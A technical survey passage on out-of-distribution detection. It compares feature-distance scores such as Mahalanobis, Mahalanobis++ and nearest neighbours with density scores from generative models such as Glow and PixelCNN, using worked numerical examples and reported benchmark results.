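Ren and colleagues simulated this effect using points with 1,024 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The two ID classes had means of −1 and 1 in the first coordinate, the OOD points had means of −3 and 3, and all the other coordinates had mean 0. An OOD point is therefore about 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean in the first coordinate, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. But even an ID point has a squared distance of about 1,024, with a standard deviation of 45, because all the coordinates contribute. The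 distances of ID and OOD points therefore overlap, and the AUROC was 83%, although the first coordinate alone separates the groups perfectly.

The remedy is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels, and subtract the distance under it. If d_0(z) is this background distance, the relative Mahalanobis score is

S(x) = −min over c of [d_c(z) − d_0(z)]

In the simulation, the background Gaussian is almost identical to the class Gaussians in the 1,023 uninformative coordinates, so these coordinates' contributions cancel. In the first coordinate, the background Gaussian is wide enough to cover both classes. ID points have an average distance of about 1 under both models, so the difference is near 0. An OOD point has a distance of about 65 under its nearest class and 8.5 under the background, so the difference is about 56, and the AUROC rises to 100%.

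The score is also, up to constants, a likelihood ratio between the best-fitting class and the background. The background Gaussian replaces the unknown OOD density in the ideal score. This suits near-OOD inputs, which broadly resemble the training data but fit none of its classes.

Relative Mahalanobis distance works poorly on some far-OOD inputs. In the simulation, an input 100 standard deviations out in one of the uninformative coordinates would add 10,000 to both distances, and the subtraction would remove almost all of it. Plain Mahalanobis distance would flag such an input. Real networks sometimes show a similar trade-off. For a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, Müller and Hein (2025) report in *Mahalanobis++* that the relative version lowered FPR95 from 66.8% to 55.8% on NINCO, a near-OOD set, but raised the average over five sets, three of them far-OOD, from 45.9% to 55.6%.

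On networks trained from scratch, Ren and colleagues measured these AUROCs:

| ID and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| DNA of known and new bacteria | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |

The relative score fixed a clear failure, but it performed only slightly better than the much simpler softmax score. Plain Mahalanobis was also unstable on the bacteria test. Its AUROC fell from 66% early in training to 53% later, while the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%.

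The correction was mostly unnecessary for large pretrained models that had been fine-tuned (trained further) on the ID classes. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised plain Mahalanobis from 67.2% to 94.4% and relative Mahalanobis from 79.9% to 93.1%. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that carry no information about the classes. The bacteria data were again an exception, with plain Mahalanobis at 55.9% and relative Mahalanobis at 72.0% after fine-tuning.

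*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix instead of subtracting a second distance. On four near-OOD tests, this raised the average AUROC of plain Mahalanobis from 68.8% to 79.8%, and it also improved relative Mahalanobis.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Both Mahalanobis scores summarise a class by its mean and a covariance matrix. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, kept the training features themselves. Their score works as follows:

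1. Divide every training feature vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1, and store the results.
2. Scale the new input's features to length 1 in the same way.
3. Find the Euclidean distance r_k to the k-th closest stored vector. The score is S(x) = −r_k.

With k = 1, a single odd training image could make all inputs near it score as in-distribution. With a larger k, an input needs several training images nearby to score that way. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100.

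The distance r_k also gives an estimate of density. If k of n training points lie within r_k of the input, the density at the input is roughly k/n divided by the volume of a ball with radius r_k. A threshold on r_k is therefore a threshold on estimated density, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the classes.

The two approaches disagree when a class is not a single cloud. Suppose the features of one class form two tight clusters, at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), perhaps because the class contains cars seen from the front and from the side. The class mean is the origin, where there are no training images at all. The origin nevertheless has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the best possible score and better than that of any real member of the class. Its nearest neighbour is about 3 away, so the nearest-neighbour score marks it as unusual. (The example uses unscaled features, because the origin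 has no direction and cannot be scaled to length 1.)

Sun and colleagues tested whether the features of each class are Gaussian using the Henze-Zirkler test, a standard test of multivariate normality. It rejected normality at the 5% level. The Mahalanobis score may still work despite this result, because with enough data the test detects departures from normality that are too small to matter for detection.

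Their comparison on CIFAR-10 is more informative. Both scores used the same ResNet-18, trained in the ordinary way, and the figures are FPR95 values.

| OOD set | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 37.9% | 29.2% |

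Mahalanobis had the lower error on three of the five sets but failed badly on the other two, so nearest neighbours did better on average. For a developer who can't predict which OOD inputs will turn up, avoiding such failures may matter more than the average.

Sun and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distances did not work well on the unmodified features of a standard classifier, and that scaling the features to unit length was essential. The original Mahalanobis score does not scale features to unit length.

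### Testing the two Gaussian assumptions

The Mahalanobis score's performance varies widely across large ImageNet classifiers. On NINCO, a dataset whose makers removed images of ImageNet classes, the score had an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with an ImageNet accuracy of 87.1%. Its FPR95 was only 31.3% with a ViT, an earlier transformer design, that was trained with the augreg (augmentation and regularisation) recipe and had a lower accuracy of 84.5%.

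Müller and Hein looked for the cause in the two assumptions behind the score:

- The features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution.
- The covariance matrix is the same for all classes.

Müller and Hein tested whether the features have a Gaussian shape in two ways, one of which uses the length of the feature vectors. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all vectors have about the same length, because the squared length is a sum of many terms whose random variations largely cancel. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, the length averages about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. In general, the expected squared length is the sum of the variances plus the squared length of the mean. Müller and Hein prove that the probability that the squared length differs from this value by at least ε is at most its variance divided by ε².

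Artificial features drawn from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B varied little in length within each class, as the theory predicts. The lengths of the model's real features varied much more, both within and between classes, and some were extreme. The features of the augreg ViT behaved roughly as a Gaussian model predicts.

The other test of shape used quantile-quantile plots. Müller and Hein subtracted the class means from the features, picked a few directions in feature space and compared the sorted values along each direction with those expected from a normal distribution. Gaussian data would give a straight line. SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another transformer, had far more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, while the augreg ViT came close to the line.

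To test whether classes share a covariance matrix, they compared the variance of each class with the shared variance in a random direction, and averaged the squared relative difference over all directions. If Σ_i is the covariance matrix of class i and d the number of features, this average is

(2 tr(A²) + tr(A)²) / (d(d + 2)), with A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ_i − Σ) Σ^(−1/2)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If a class had 1.5 times the shared variance in every direction, the result would be 0.5² = 0.25. Averaged over all classes, it was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3 and 0.05 for the augreg ViT. For the two networks with poor detection, class variances thus typically differ from the shared variance by about half. For the augreg ViT, the typical difference is just over a fifth.

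Using one shared variance for all classes can misrank inputs when some classes are more spread out than others. Suppose one class has a variance of 1 along some axis and another, equally common class has a variance of 9, so the shared variance is 5. An input 4 units from the mean of the narrow class is 4 standard deviations out, but its squared distance is only 16/5 = 3.2. An ordinary member of the wide class, 6 units or 2 standard deviations from its mean, has a squared distance of 36/5 = 7.2, so the detector would flag it before the more unusual input.

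### How feature length distorts the distance

Müller and Hein found that on SwinV2-B, Mahalanobis distance increased with the length of the feature vector for both ID and OOD inputs. Many OOD images had short feature vectors, so the detector accepted them as ID. Artificially lengthening the feature vectors of OOD images improved detection and shortening them worsened it, which supports a causal role for length. The augreg ViT showed no link between length and score.

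This also explains some failures on images that should be easy to reject, such as a plain black square. An image with little variation often produces weak activations and so a short feature vector. A collection of 17 synthetic sets of easy-to-reject images serves as a basic check for detectors. If an FPR95 of 10% or more counts as a failure, the Mahalanobis score failed on 10 of the 17 sets with SwinV2 and on 14 with a ViT pretrained on images and captions.

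*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) offers a possible explanation for the short features. Before training, a network maps nearly all inputs to features close to a single point. Each training step then moves an input's features by an amount that depends on how similar the input is to the training examples, as measured by the network's gradients. The features of inputs unlike the training data move little and stay near the starting point, so they are short if that point is close to the origin.

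Huang and colleagues built a score on this idea. They estimate the point by averaging the features of random-noise images, and use the distance from it as the score. A larger distance means the input is more like the training data, so the score needs no minus sign. On two large face datasets, its AUROC was about 5 points higher than that of other methods. However, Müller and Hein found pretrained models in which OOD features were longer than ID features, so short features are not a reliable sign of an OOD input.

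### Mahalanobis++

The remedy in *Mahalanobis++* is to scale all features to length 1 before doing anything else:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

Scaling to unit length turns both (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) into (0.6, 0.8). Mahalanobis++ computes the class means and the covariance matrix from the scaled training features and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. Some methods, such as CIDER, include this scaling during training, but Mahalanobis++ applies it to networks already trained without it.

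Features scaled to length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, so they can't follow a Gaussian distribution exactly. They only have to fit the Gaussian model better than the unscaled features, and for most networks they did. The quantile plots were closer to the straight line after scaling, and the measure of variance mismatch fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3. It stayed at 0.05 for the augreg ViT.

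Scaling also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID test images, SwinV2-B wrongly flagged images from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes before scaling and 728 after. If the shared covariance matrix suited all classes equally well, the false alarms should come from nearly all of them.

Müller and Hein then tested 44 publicly available ImageNet models. The table gives FPR95 averaged over the models, for five OOD sets together and for NINCO alone. ViM is the score that combines features and logits.

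| Score | Five OOD sets | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% | 58.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 61.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 54.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 49.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 42.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 38.9% | 43.2% |

Scaling improved the plain score on 41 of the 44 models and the relative score on 39. Mahalanobis++ was the best method on 30 models, including four of the five with the lowest error rates. It also passed all 17 synthetic checks on the three models whose results appear in the paper's main text.

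On NINCO, scaling cut the FPR95 of SwinV2-B from 58.2% to 31.3%. The best result came from the large version of ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network, whose FPR95 fell from 34.6% to 18.4% with scaling, so it still accepted almost one in five OOD images.

The NINCO results are more trustworthy because most of the other OOD sets contain some images of ImageNet classes, and a detector is marked wrong for accepting them. On NINCO, the relative score did about as well as the plain one when both used unit-length features. The background Gaussian therefore seems to correct little on near-OOD inputs that scaling the features to unit length doesn't already correct.

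The three models that got worse were two augreg ViTs and a ResNet-50. For the ViT from the earlier comparison, FPR95 on NINCO rose from 31.3% to 35.7%. Its feature lengths were already close to what a Gaussian model predicts, so scaling had little to correct and may have removed useful information. These exceptions fit the explanation well, and they give developers a reason to examine a network's feature lengths before choosing between the two versions.

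Nearest neighbours did worse than even the unscaled Mahalanobis score on these models, although it uses unit-length features. The covariance matrix, and not just the scaling, must therefore contribute a good deal to the effectiveness of Mahalanobis++. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Sun and colleagues found that nearest neighbours did better than Mahalanobis on average. On CIFAR-100, Müller and Hein got an average FPR95 across eight models of 50.9% for nearest neighbours, 52.5% for Mahalanobis and 44.1% for Mahalanobis++.

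### Distance to the decision boundary

A detector can also measure how far an input's features are from the point where the classifier would change its answer. Liu and Qin (2024), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, call their version fDBD. If the network predicts class p, the estimated distance to the boundary with another class c is

D_c(z) = (f_p − f_c) / ‖w_p − w_c‖

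where f_p and f_c are the two logits and w_p and w_c the weights that the last layer uses to compute them. With logits of 5 and 2 and a weight difference of length 1.5, the distance is 2. The formula gives the distance to the place where class c overtakes class p. Some third class might still be ahead there, so the true distance can be larger, but for the class with the nearest boundary the formula is exact.

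ID features tend to be further from the boundaries, since the classifier is usually more decided about them. But for ID and OOD inputs alike, Liu and Qin found that boundary distances grow as the features move away from the mean of all training features, μ. They therefore average D_c(z) over all the classes other than p and divide by that deviation:

S(x) = average of D_c(z) / ‖z − μ‖

The division also prevents the score from growing without limit as the features get longer in a fixed direction. The logit gap and the deviation grow at the same rate, so their ratio approaches a constant. That constant need not be low, so the detector can still accept a very distant input as in-distribution.

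On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, fDBD had an average FPR95 of 31.1%, compared with 33.7% for nearest neighbours, 36.4% for Mahalanobis and 44.9% for energy. It adds almost no computing time and needs only one stored mean. On the 44 ImageNet models of Müller and Hein, its average FPR95 was 47.8%, slightly better than nearest neighbours but much worse than both versions of Mahalanobis.

### Bounding boxes

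A bounding box records only the smallest and largest values that each feature takes on the training data. An early method with bounding boxes accepted an input only if its features fell inside a box for the predicted class. Yahiaoui and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no decision with a graded score, Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring.

Box-based detectors divide the training images of each class into clusters and build one box per cluster, with a range for each feature. For a new input, they either count the features that fall outside a box or add up how far outside they are. They take the lowest result among the boxes of the predicted class, and the score is the negative of that result. Suppose a box covers the range 0 to 2 for one feature and 1 to 3 for another. An input with the values 2.5 and 0 is outside both ranges, so its count is 2 and its total distance is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

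Several boxes per class let the method handle a class with two separate clusters, as nearest neighbours does, without storing every training vector. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, however, a box ignores correlations between features. If two features always rise and fall together, the training data lie along a diagonal, but the box around them includes the empty corners on either side, and an input in one of those corners counts as normal. Smaller clusters reduce this empty space but make each box's limits less reliable.

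When the classifier is unsure of the class, using only the predicted class's boxes can give a misleading score. A second version therefore computes the total for every class and averages the totals, weighted by the softmax probabilities. With the counting score, this raised the AUROC for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 91.8% to 95.1% on far-OOD inputs and from 75.5% to 78.6% on near-OOD inputs. The best of the other distance scores in the main comparison, which did not include Mahalanobis++, reached 90.2% and 77.0%.

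The good results may come less from the boxes than from the extra features the method monitors. Besides the usual features, it tracks the minimum, the maximum and the share of positive activations in each channel of some earlier convolutional layers. On CIFAR-10, the method's far-OOD AUROC with last-layer features alone was 92.5%, about the same as the 93.0% of nearest neighbours. Adding the earlier layers raised the method's AUROC to 94.5%. On CIFAR-100, they raised the far-OOD AUROC from 83.5% to 88.0% but lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 79.6% to 77.5%. Yahiaoui and colleagues attribute the drop to early layers capturing information such as edges and colours, which near-OOD images largely share with the training data.

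## Density scores from generative models

A density score comes from a model of the inputs, so it needs no classifier or class labels. A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. Many generative models also assign a density p(x) to every input x, and the score is usually the log-likelihood, S(x) = log p(x).

Deep generative models of images often assign higher density to OOD images than to ID images, which undermines the use of low density as a sign of an OOD input. This is unexpected because training raises the density of ID data. Density has to integrate to 1 over all possible inputs, so raising it in one place lowers it elsewhere, and inputs unlike the training data should get very little.

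### How a generative model assigns a density

An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts an image one value at a time. It gives each pixel value a probability that depends on the earlier ones, and the log-likelihood of the image is the sum of the logarithms:

log p(x) = Σ log p(x_d | x_1, …, x_(d−1))

A normalizing flow such as Glow learns an invertible function f that turns each image into a vector z = f(x) of the same size. Training shapes f so that these vectors follow a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of an image then has two parts:

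log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second part, the volume term, measures how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Suppose x is a single number and f(x) = x/2. For x = 2, z is 1, where the standard normal density is 0.242. Because f packs points twice as tightly, the density at x is half the density at z, or 0.121.

Variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an input into a short code and rebuild it, can only approximate the likelihood. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, can also approximate it.

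### House numbers that outscore the training photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed the likelihood of images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They report bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

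| Images given to Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| Images of a single constant colour | 0.589 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the average log-likelihood of the SVHN house numbers is about 3,300 bits per image higher than that of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods is shifted upward, so a few outliers do not explain the difference. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) later reported AUROCs for separating the two sets by likelihood of 6.3% with a flow and 6.4% with a diffusion model, which means that both models gave the SVHN image the higher likelihood in about 94% of pairs.

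PixelCNN and a VAE behaved like Glow. Models trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to the clothes. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference, and the gap existed throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would not work either, because the effect is not symmetric, and a Glow model trained on house numbers does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs.

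Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term. The other part of Glow's log-likelihood was slightly lower for images of house numbers, as it should be, but a much higher volume term outweighed it. They then trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and it still assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers.

Their explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. Near the mean, a quadratic approximates the log-density. If two datasets share that mean, the difference between their average log-likelihoods is about

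½ tr(H(Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR))

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-density and the Σ are the covariance matrices of the pixels. For the constant-volume Glow, H is negative whatever weights the model has learned, so data with less variance get a higher likelihood. Summed over the image, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The approximation is crude, but it made a prediction that held up: moving all pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, raised the likelihood of both datasets.

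Zhang and Wischik show that OOD inputs can have a higher average log-density than ID inputs even in one dimension. Suppose the ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model has learned it perfectly. ID inputs then have an average log-density of −1.42. OOD inputs with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1 have an average of −0.92, because they all lie close to the peak. A detector that looks for low density therefore cannot find them.

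### High density with almost no probability

The models trained on CIFAR-10 never generate house numbers, even though they give them a higher density than photographs. A standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions shows how this can happen. Its log-density is

log p(x) = −500 log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

The log-density of a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian is about −919 at the origin. A typical sample has a squared length of about 1,000, so its log-density is about −1,419. The density at the origin is therefore about e^500, or 10^217, times higher than at a typical sample.

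Samples nevertheless almost never fall near the origin, because the region around it has so little volume. As with the Gaussian features discussed earlier, nearly all samples have about the same length, here 31.6. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, and in high dimensions the volume matters more. A ball of radius 31.6 has 2^1000, or about 10^301, times the volume of a ball with half that radius, while the density at its edge is only about 10^163 times lower.

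Constant-colour images are a plausible counterpart of the origin of a high-dimensional Gaussian. Glow assigns them a very high density but would almost never generate them.

### Typicality tests

If ID inputs lie where most of the probability is and not where the density peaks, a detector could flag densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this idea into a test. It compares minus the log-likelihood of an input with the model's entropy H, which is the average of that quantity over the model's own distribution. For one input, the score is

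S(x) = −|−log p(x) − H|

In the Gaussian example, the entropy H is about 1,419 and the origin's negative log-likelihood is 919, so the origin scores −500. The test therefore flags the origin, which a plain density score would rank above every sample.

Nalisnick and colleagues estimate H by averaging over the training images. They apply the test to batches of M inputs, whose average log-likelihood varies less than that of a single input. They set the threshold by drawing many batches of M held-out ID images.

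With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches. It also wrongly flagged about 1% of in-distribution batches. This is a large improvement on plain likelihood, but it depends heavily on averaging over a batch. A detector that checks inputs one at a time can't do this unless its user can assume that neighbouring inputs come from the same source.

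The test also fails whenever ID and OOD inputs have similar likelihoods. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. For Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the estimated entropy than the average for held-out faces was, so no threshold could have worked. Results also depend on the model. With clothes as the ID data and letters as the OOD data, the test flagged 99% of letter batches of two when it used a VAE, but only 1% of batches of 25 when it used PixelCNN.

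Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on an arbitrary choice of what to measure. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the origin has an atypical length, but the average of its coordinates, 0, is typical. The point (1, 1, …, 1) has a typical length of 31.6, but the average of its coordinates, 1, is about 32 standard deviations from the expected value of 0. Measuring the log-likelihood instead does not remove the arbitrariness, because the log-likelihood depends on how the data are represented.

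### Density depends on the coordinates

Suppose the brightness x of a pixel is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every value has a density of 1. Storing the square, y = x², loses no information, but the density of y is 1/(2√y). The values x = 0.1 and x = 0.9, which had equal densities, become y = 0.01 and y = 0.81, with densities of 5 and 0.56. Squaring pushes dark values together and spreads bright ones apart, so a density detector would now score the bright pixel as nine times less normal than the dark one.

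Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density scores are unreliable even with a perfect model. With unlimited data, they maintain, an invertible change in how a computer records an object should not affect whether it is an anomaly, but such a change can alter its density score. Under weak conditions, an invertible function can map any given distribution to a uniform distribution over a cube. In the new coordinates, all inputs have the same density, so neither density scores nor typicality tests can tell any two inputs apart. Other invertible functions can give each point almost any density, and can even reverse the ranking of points by density. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example with Gaussian data in which a change of variables makes a density-based search fail.

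Under this argument, density scores may still work on ordinary pixels, but their success depends on an unstated assumption that pixels, or whichever other coordinates the developer chose, are the right ones for the purpose. Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating such assumptions.

Kamkari and colleagues are not convinced that the choice of coordinates explains the failure on house numbers. They note that such explanations assume that ID and OOD inputs overlap, and they find it very plausible that no image could belong to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The true density of CIFAR-10 on house numbers would then be practically zero in any reasonable coordinates, and the high density that the models assign to them would remain unexplained.

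### Likelihood ratios with a background model

A ratio of two densities does not depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed using a ratio in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* after likelihood alone worked poorly on DNA sequences. They trained an autoregressive model on sequences from known bacteria and used its likelihood to detect sequences from newly discovered ones, but the AUROC was only 62.6%. The likelihood depended strongly on a sequence's GC-content (its share of the letters G and C), which is a poor indicator of whether a bacterium is new.

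Suppose a model has learned that G and C each make up 30% of the letters and A and T 20% each. A 100-letter sequence with 70 G's and C's then scores 20 × log(0.3/0.2) = 8.1 nats higher than one with 50, from letter frequencies alone. This difference can easily hide the patterns that distinguish one bacterium from another.

The remedy is a second model, the background model, with the same design. Ren and colleagues train it on corrupted ID data, in which they replace each letter at random with some probability μ, typically between 0.1 and 0.2. The corruption destroys specific patterns but roughly preserves the overall letter frequencies. The score is the difference between the log-likelihoods:

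S(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

If both models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels in the ratio, and only the specific patterns affect the score. On the bacteria data, the ratio raised the AUROC to 75.5%. The relative Mahalanobis distance later applied the same idea to features.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that an input splits into independent background and meaningful parts. The amount of corruption, μ, also has to be right. Ren and colleagues tuned it on OOD validation data different from the final test set, though they report that simulated OOD data can also work.

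The name "likelihood ratio" can mislead readers with a background in statistics. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) notes that the classical likelihood-ratio statistic compares the trained model with one refitted to the new data. Testing a single image this way would mean fitting a generative model to that image alone.

### Correcting for image complexity

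*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), by Serrà and colleagues, replaces the background model with an ordinary compression program. They had noticed that simple images get high likelihoods. In one of their experiments, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes, they started from random noise and averaged neighbouring pixels over larger and larger areas, and the likelihood rose as the image became simpler. Their score adds the size of the compressed image, L(x), in bits:

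S(x) = log₂ p(x) + L(x)

A model that gives an image a probability of 2^(−n) could in principle encode it in n bits. The score therefore measures how many bits the trained model would save compared with the general-purpose compressor. Glow's average log-likelihood is about −10,600 bits for a CIFAR-10 photograph and about −7,300 bits for a house number. If the compressor needed 14,000 bits for the photograph and 9,000 for the house number, the scores would be 3,400 and 1,700, which would correctly rank the photograph higher.

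The correction requires no further training, but it favours complicated images whether or not they are in-distribution. For example, a model trained on house numbers correctly gives photographs a low likelihood, but the correction partly offsets this by raising their scores, because photographs are harder to compress.

### Whether the ratio is a repair

Serrà and colleagues' score is also a likelihood ratio. A compressor that needs L(x) bits for an image implicitly assigns it a probability proportional to 2^(−L(x)), and the score compares the trained model with this implied distribution. Zhang and Wischik use such rewritings to argue that the ratio is the principled score, as the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies, and that the density score is the special case in which p_OOD is constant. Most papers instead present the ratio as a fix for a density score that fails for unclear reasons.

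They support this with a Bayesian argument. Let r be the ratio p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x) and π the share of OOD inputs in use. The probability that x is OOD is

πr / (πr + 1 − π)

The probability that an input x is OOD depends only on π, the fraction of inputs that are OOD, and the density ratio r = p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x). For any fixed π, it increases with r. If one input in ten is OOD and r = 9, the probability is 50%. The density p_ID(x) alone cannot determine this probability, because computing r also requires p_OOD(x).

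Zhang and Wischik leave open how to choose a stand-in for the missing p_OOD that works for many kinds of OOD input. They suspect that real images from other sources work better than corrupted ID images, because the real images have more in common with the OOD test sets.

### Local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues combine the plain likelihood with local intrinsic dimension, which they use to measure the volume over which that density extends. Images occupy thin, curved surfaces within the space of all pixel values. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which it can change while staying on its surface. This number is lower for simple images than for complex ones.

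For example, suppose a model of three-dimensional data consists of two distant Gaussians. The one for ID data is a flat disc with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.001, and it holds 99% of the probability. The other is a thin needle with standard deviations of 0.001, 1 and 0.001, and it holds 1%. The density is about ten times higher at the centre of the needle than at the centre of the disc, yet only one sample in a hundred comes from the needle. A thinner needle could have a far smaller probability and an even higher density.

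This explains the asymmetry of the paradox. A model can give simple images a high density but almost no probability, because they fill so little volume. If it gave a high density to images more complex than its training data, they would also have a high probability, and the model would generate them. The volume argument doesn't explain why a model would put any density on house numbers. Kamkari and colleagues explain this using earlier findings that flows respond mainly to local details and correlations between nearby pixels, which house numbers and photographs share.

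The inverse of a flow f turns vectors back into images. The detector estimates an input's intrinsic dimension by counting the directions that this inverse stretches by more than a small limit, which is set using the training data. It has one threshold for likelihood and another for intrinsic dimension, and flags an input that falls below either.

The table gives AUROCs for several scores computed with the same flows.

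| Training set and OOD set | Likelihood | Background ratio | Complexity correction | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes, digits | 7.3% | 66.6% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
| Clothes, Omniglot characters | 8.5% | 63.9% | 93.5% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 6.3% | 29.9% | 83.5% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, faces | 39.1% | 39.6% | 47.9% | 65.5% |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 30.2% | 77.1% | 98.7% |
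| House numbers, faces | 99.6% | 9.9% | 63.9% | 99.6% |

Most papers leave out cases where plain likelihood already works, such as those in the last two rows. In these cases, the background ratio and the complexity correction both do much worse than plain likelihood. If developers don't know whether the OOD inputs will be simpler or more complex than the training data, these corrections can hurt detection as much as they help.

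The two-threshold results look better than a deployed detector's would. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and the AUROC in the table uses the best pair at each rate, which only someone with OOD data could identify. Choosing the best pair also means the method can't score below plain likelihood, since one possible setting switches the dimension test off. The ties in the last two rows therefore don't show that a fixed pair of thresholds would match plain likelihood. The method so far applies only to flows and diffusion models, and on faces its AUROC is 65.5% even with the best thresholds.

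### When a better density model detects worse

All these corrections start from a density model, and Li and colleagues give an example in which a better model increases the need for them. In their example, ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation.

In the earlier example of two normal distributions, the logarithm of the ideal score is 2 − 2x, so the score falls as x rises. At x = −3 the logarithm is 8, which means the input is about 2,981 times as likely under the ID distribution as under the OOD one, but a density detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs flags it. At x = 1.5 the same detector accepts an input that is about 2.7 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the ID one.

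Using the exact ID density as the score gives an AUROC of 85.5% here, while the ideal score reaches 92.1%. A badly fitted model with its mean at −2 instead of 0 also reaches 92.1%, because its density falls from left to right over nearly all the inputs that occur and so ranks them almost as the ideal score does. Moving the mean even further from the data never worsens detection, although the model then fits the data even less well. The error is harmless in this example because it shifts the mean away from the OOD inputs, and a shift in the other direction would make detection worse.

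Li and colleagues looked for the same conflict in real models. They trained flows of different sizes on faces and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The flows that fit the faces worst detected OOD images poorly, but beyond a certain point the AUROC fell as the fit improved. They also tested a diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, trained on ImageNet. They used its training loss, which approximates a bound on the likelihood, as the score. This score detected iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals reasonably well but failed completely on textures.

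One reason may be that a density model describes distinctions that users don't want to detect. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the ID data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, and an accurate model will rate every dog as far more unusual than any cat. A model of the two categories would be better for detecting other animals than a model of the breeds. The right level of detail depends on what the user means by OOD.

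### Densities of pretrained features

A classifier's features leave out much of what is in the pixels, so a density fitted to the features may be closer to the right level of detail. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) defines one such score, GEM. It uses the same class Gaussians as the Mahalanobis score but takes the log-density of the whole mixture instead of the distance to the nearest class.

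GEM scores fall as inputs move away from the training data, but softmax confidence can rise. For example, with two Gaussian classes centred at 2 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density at x = 6 is about 1/3,000 of the density at a class centre, while the top class probability is almost 100%.

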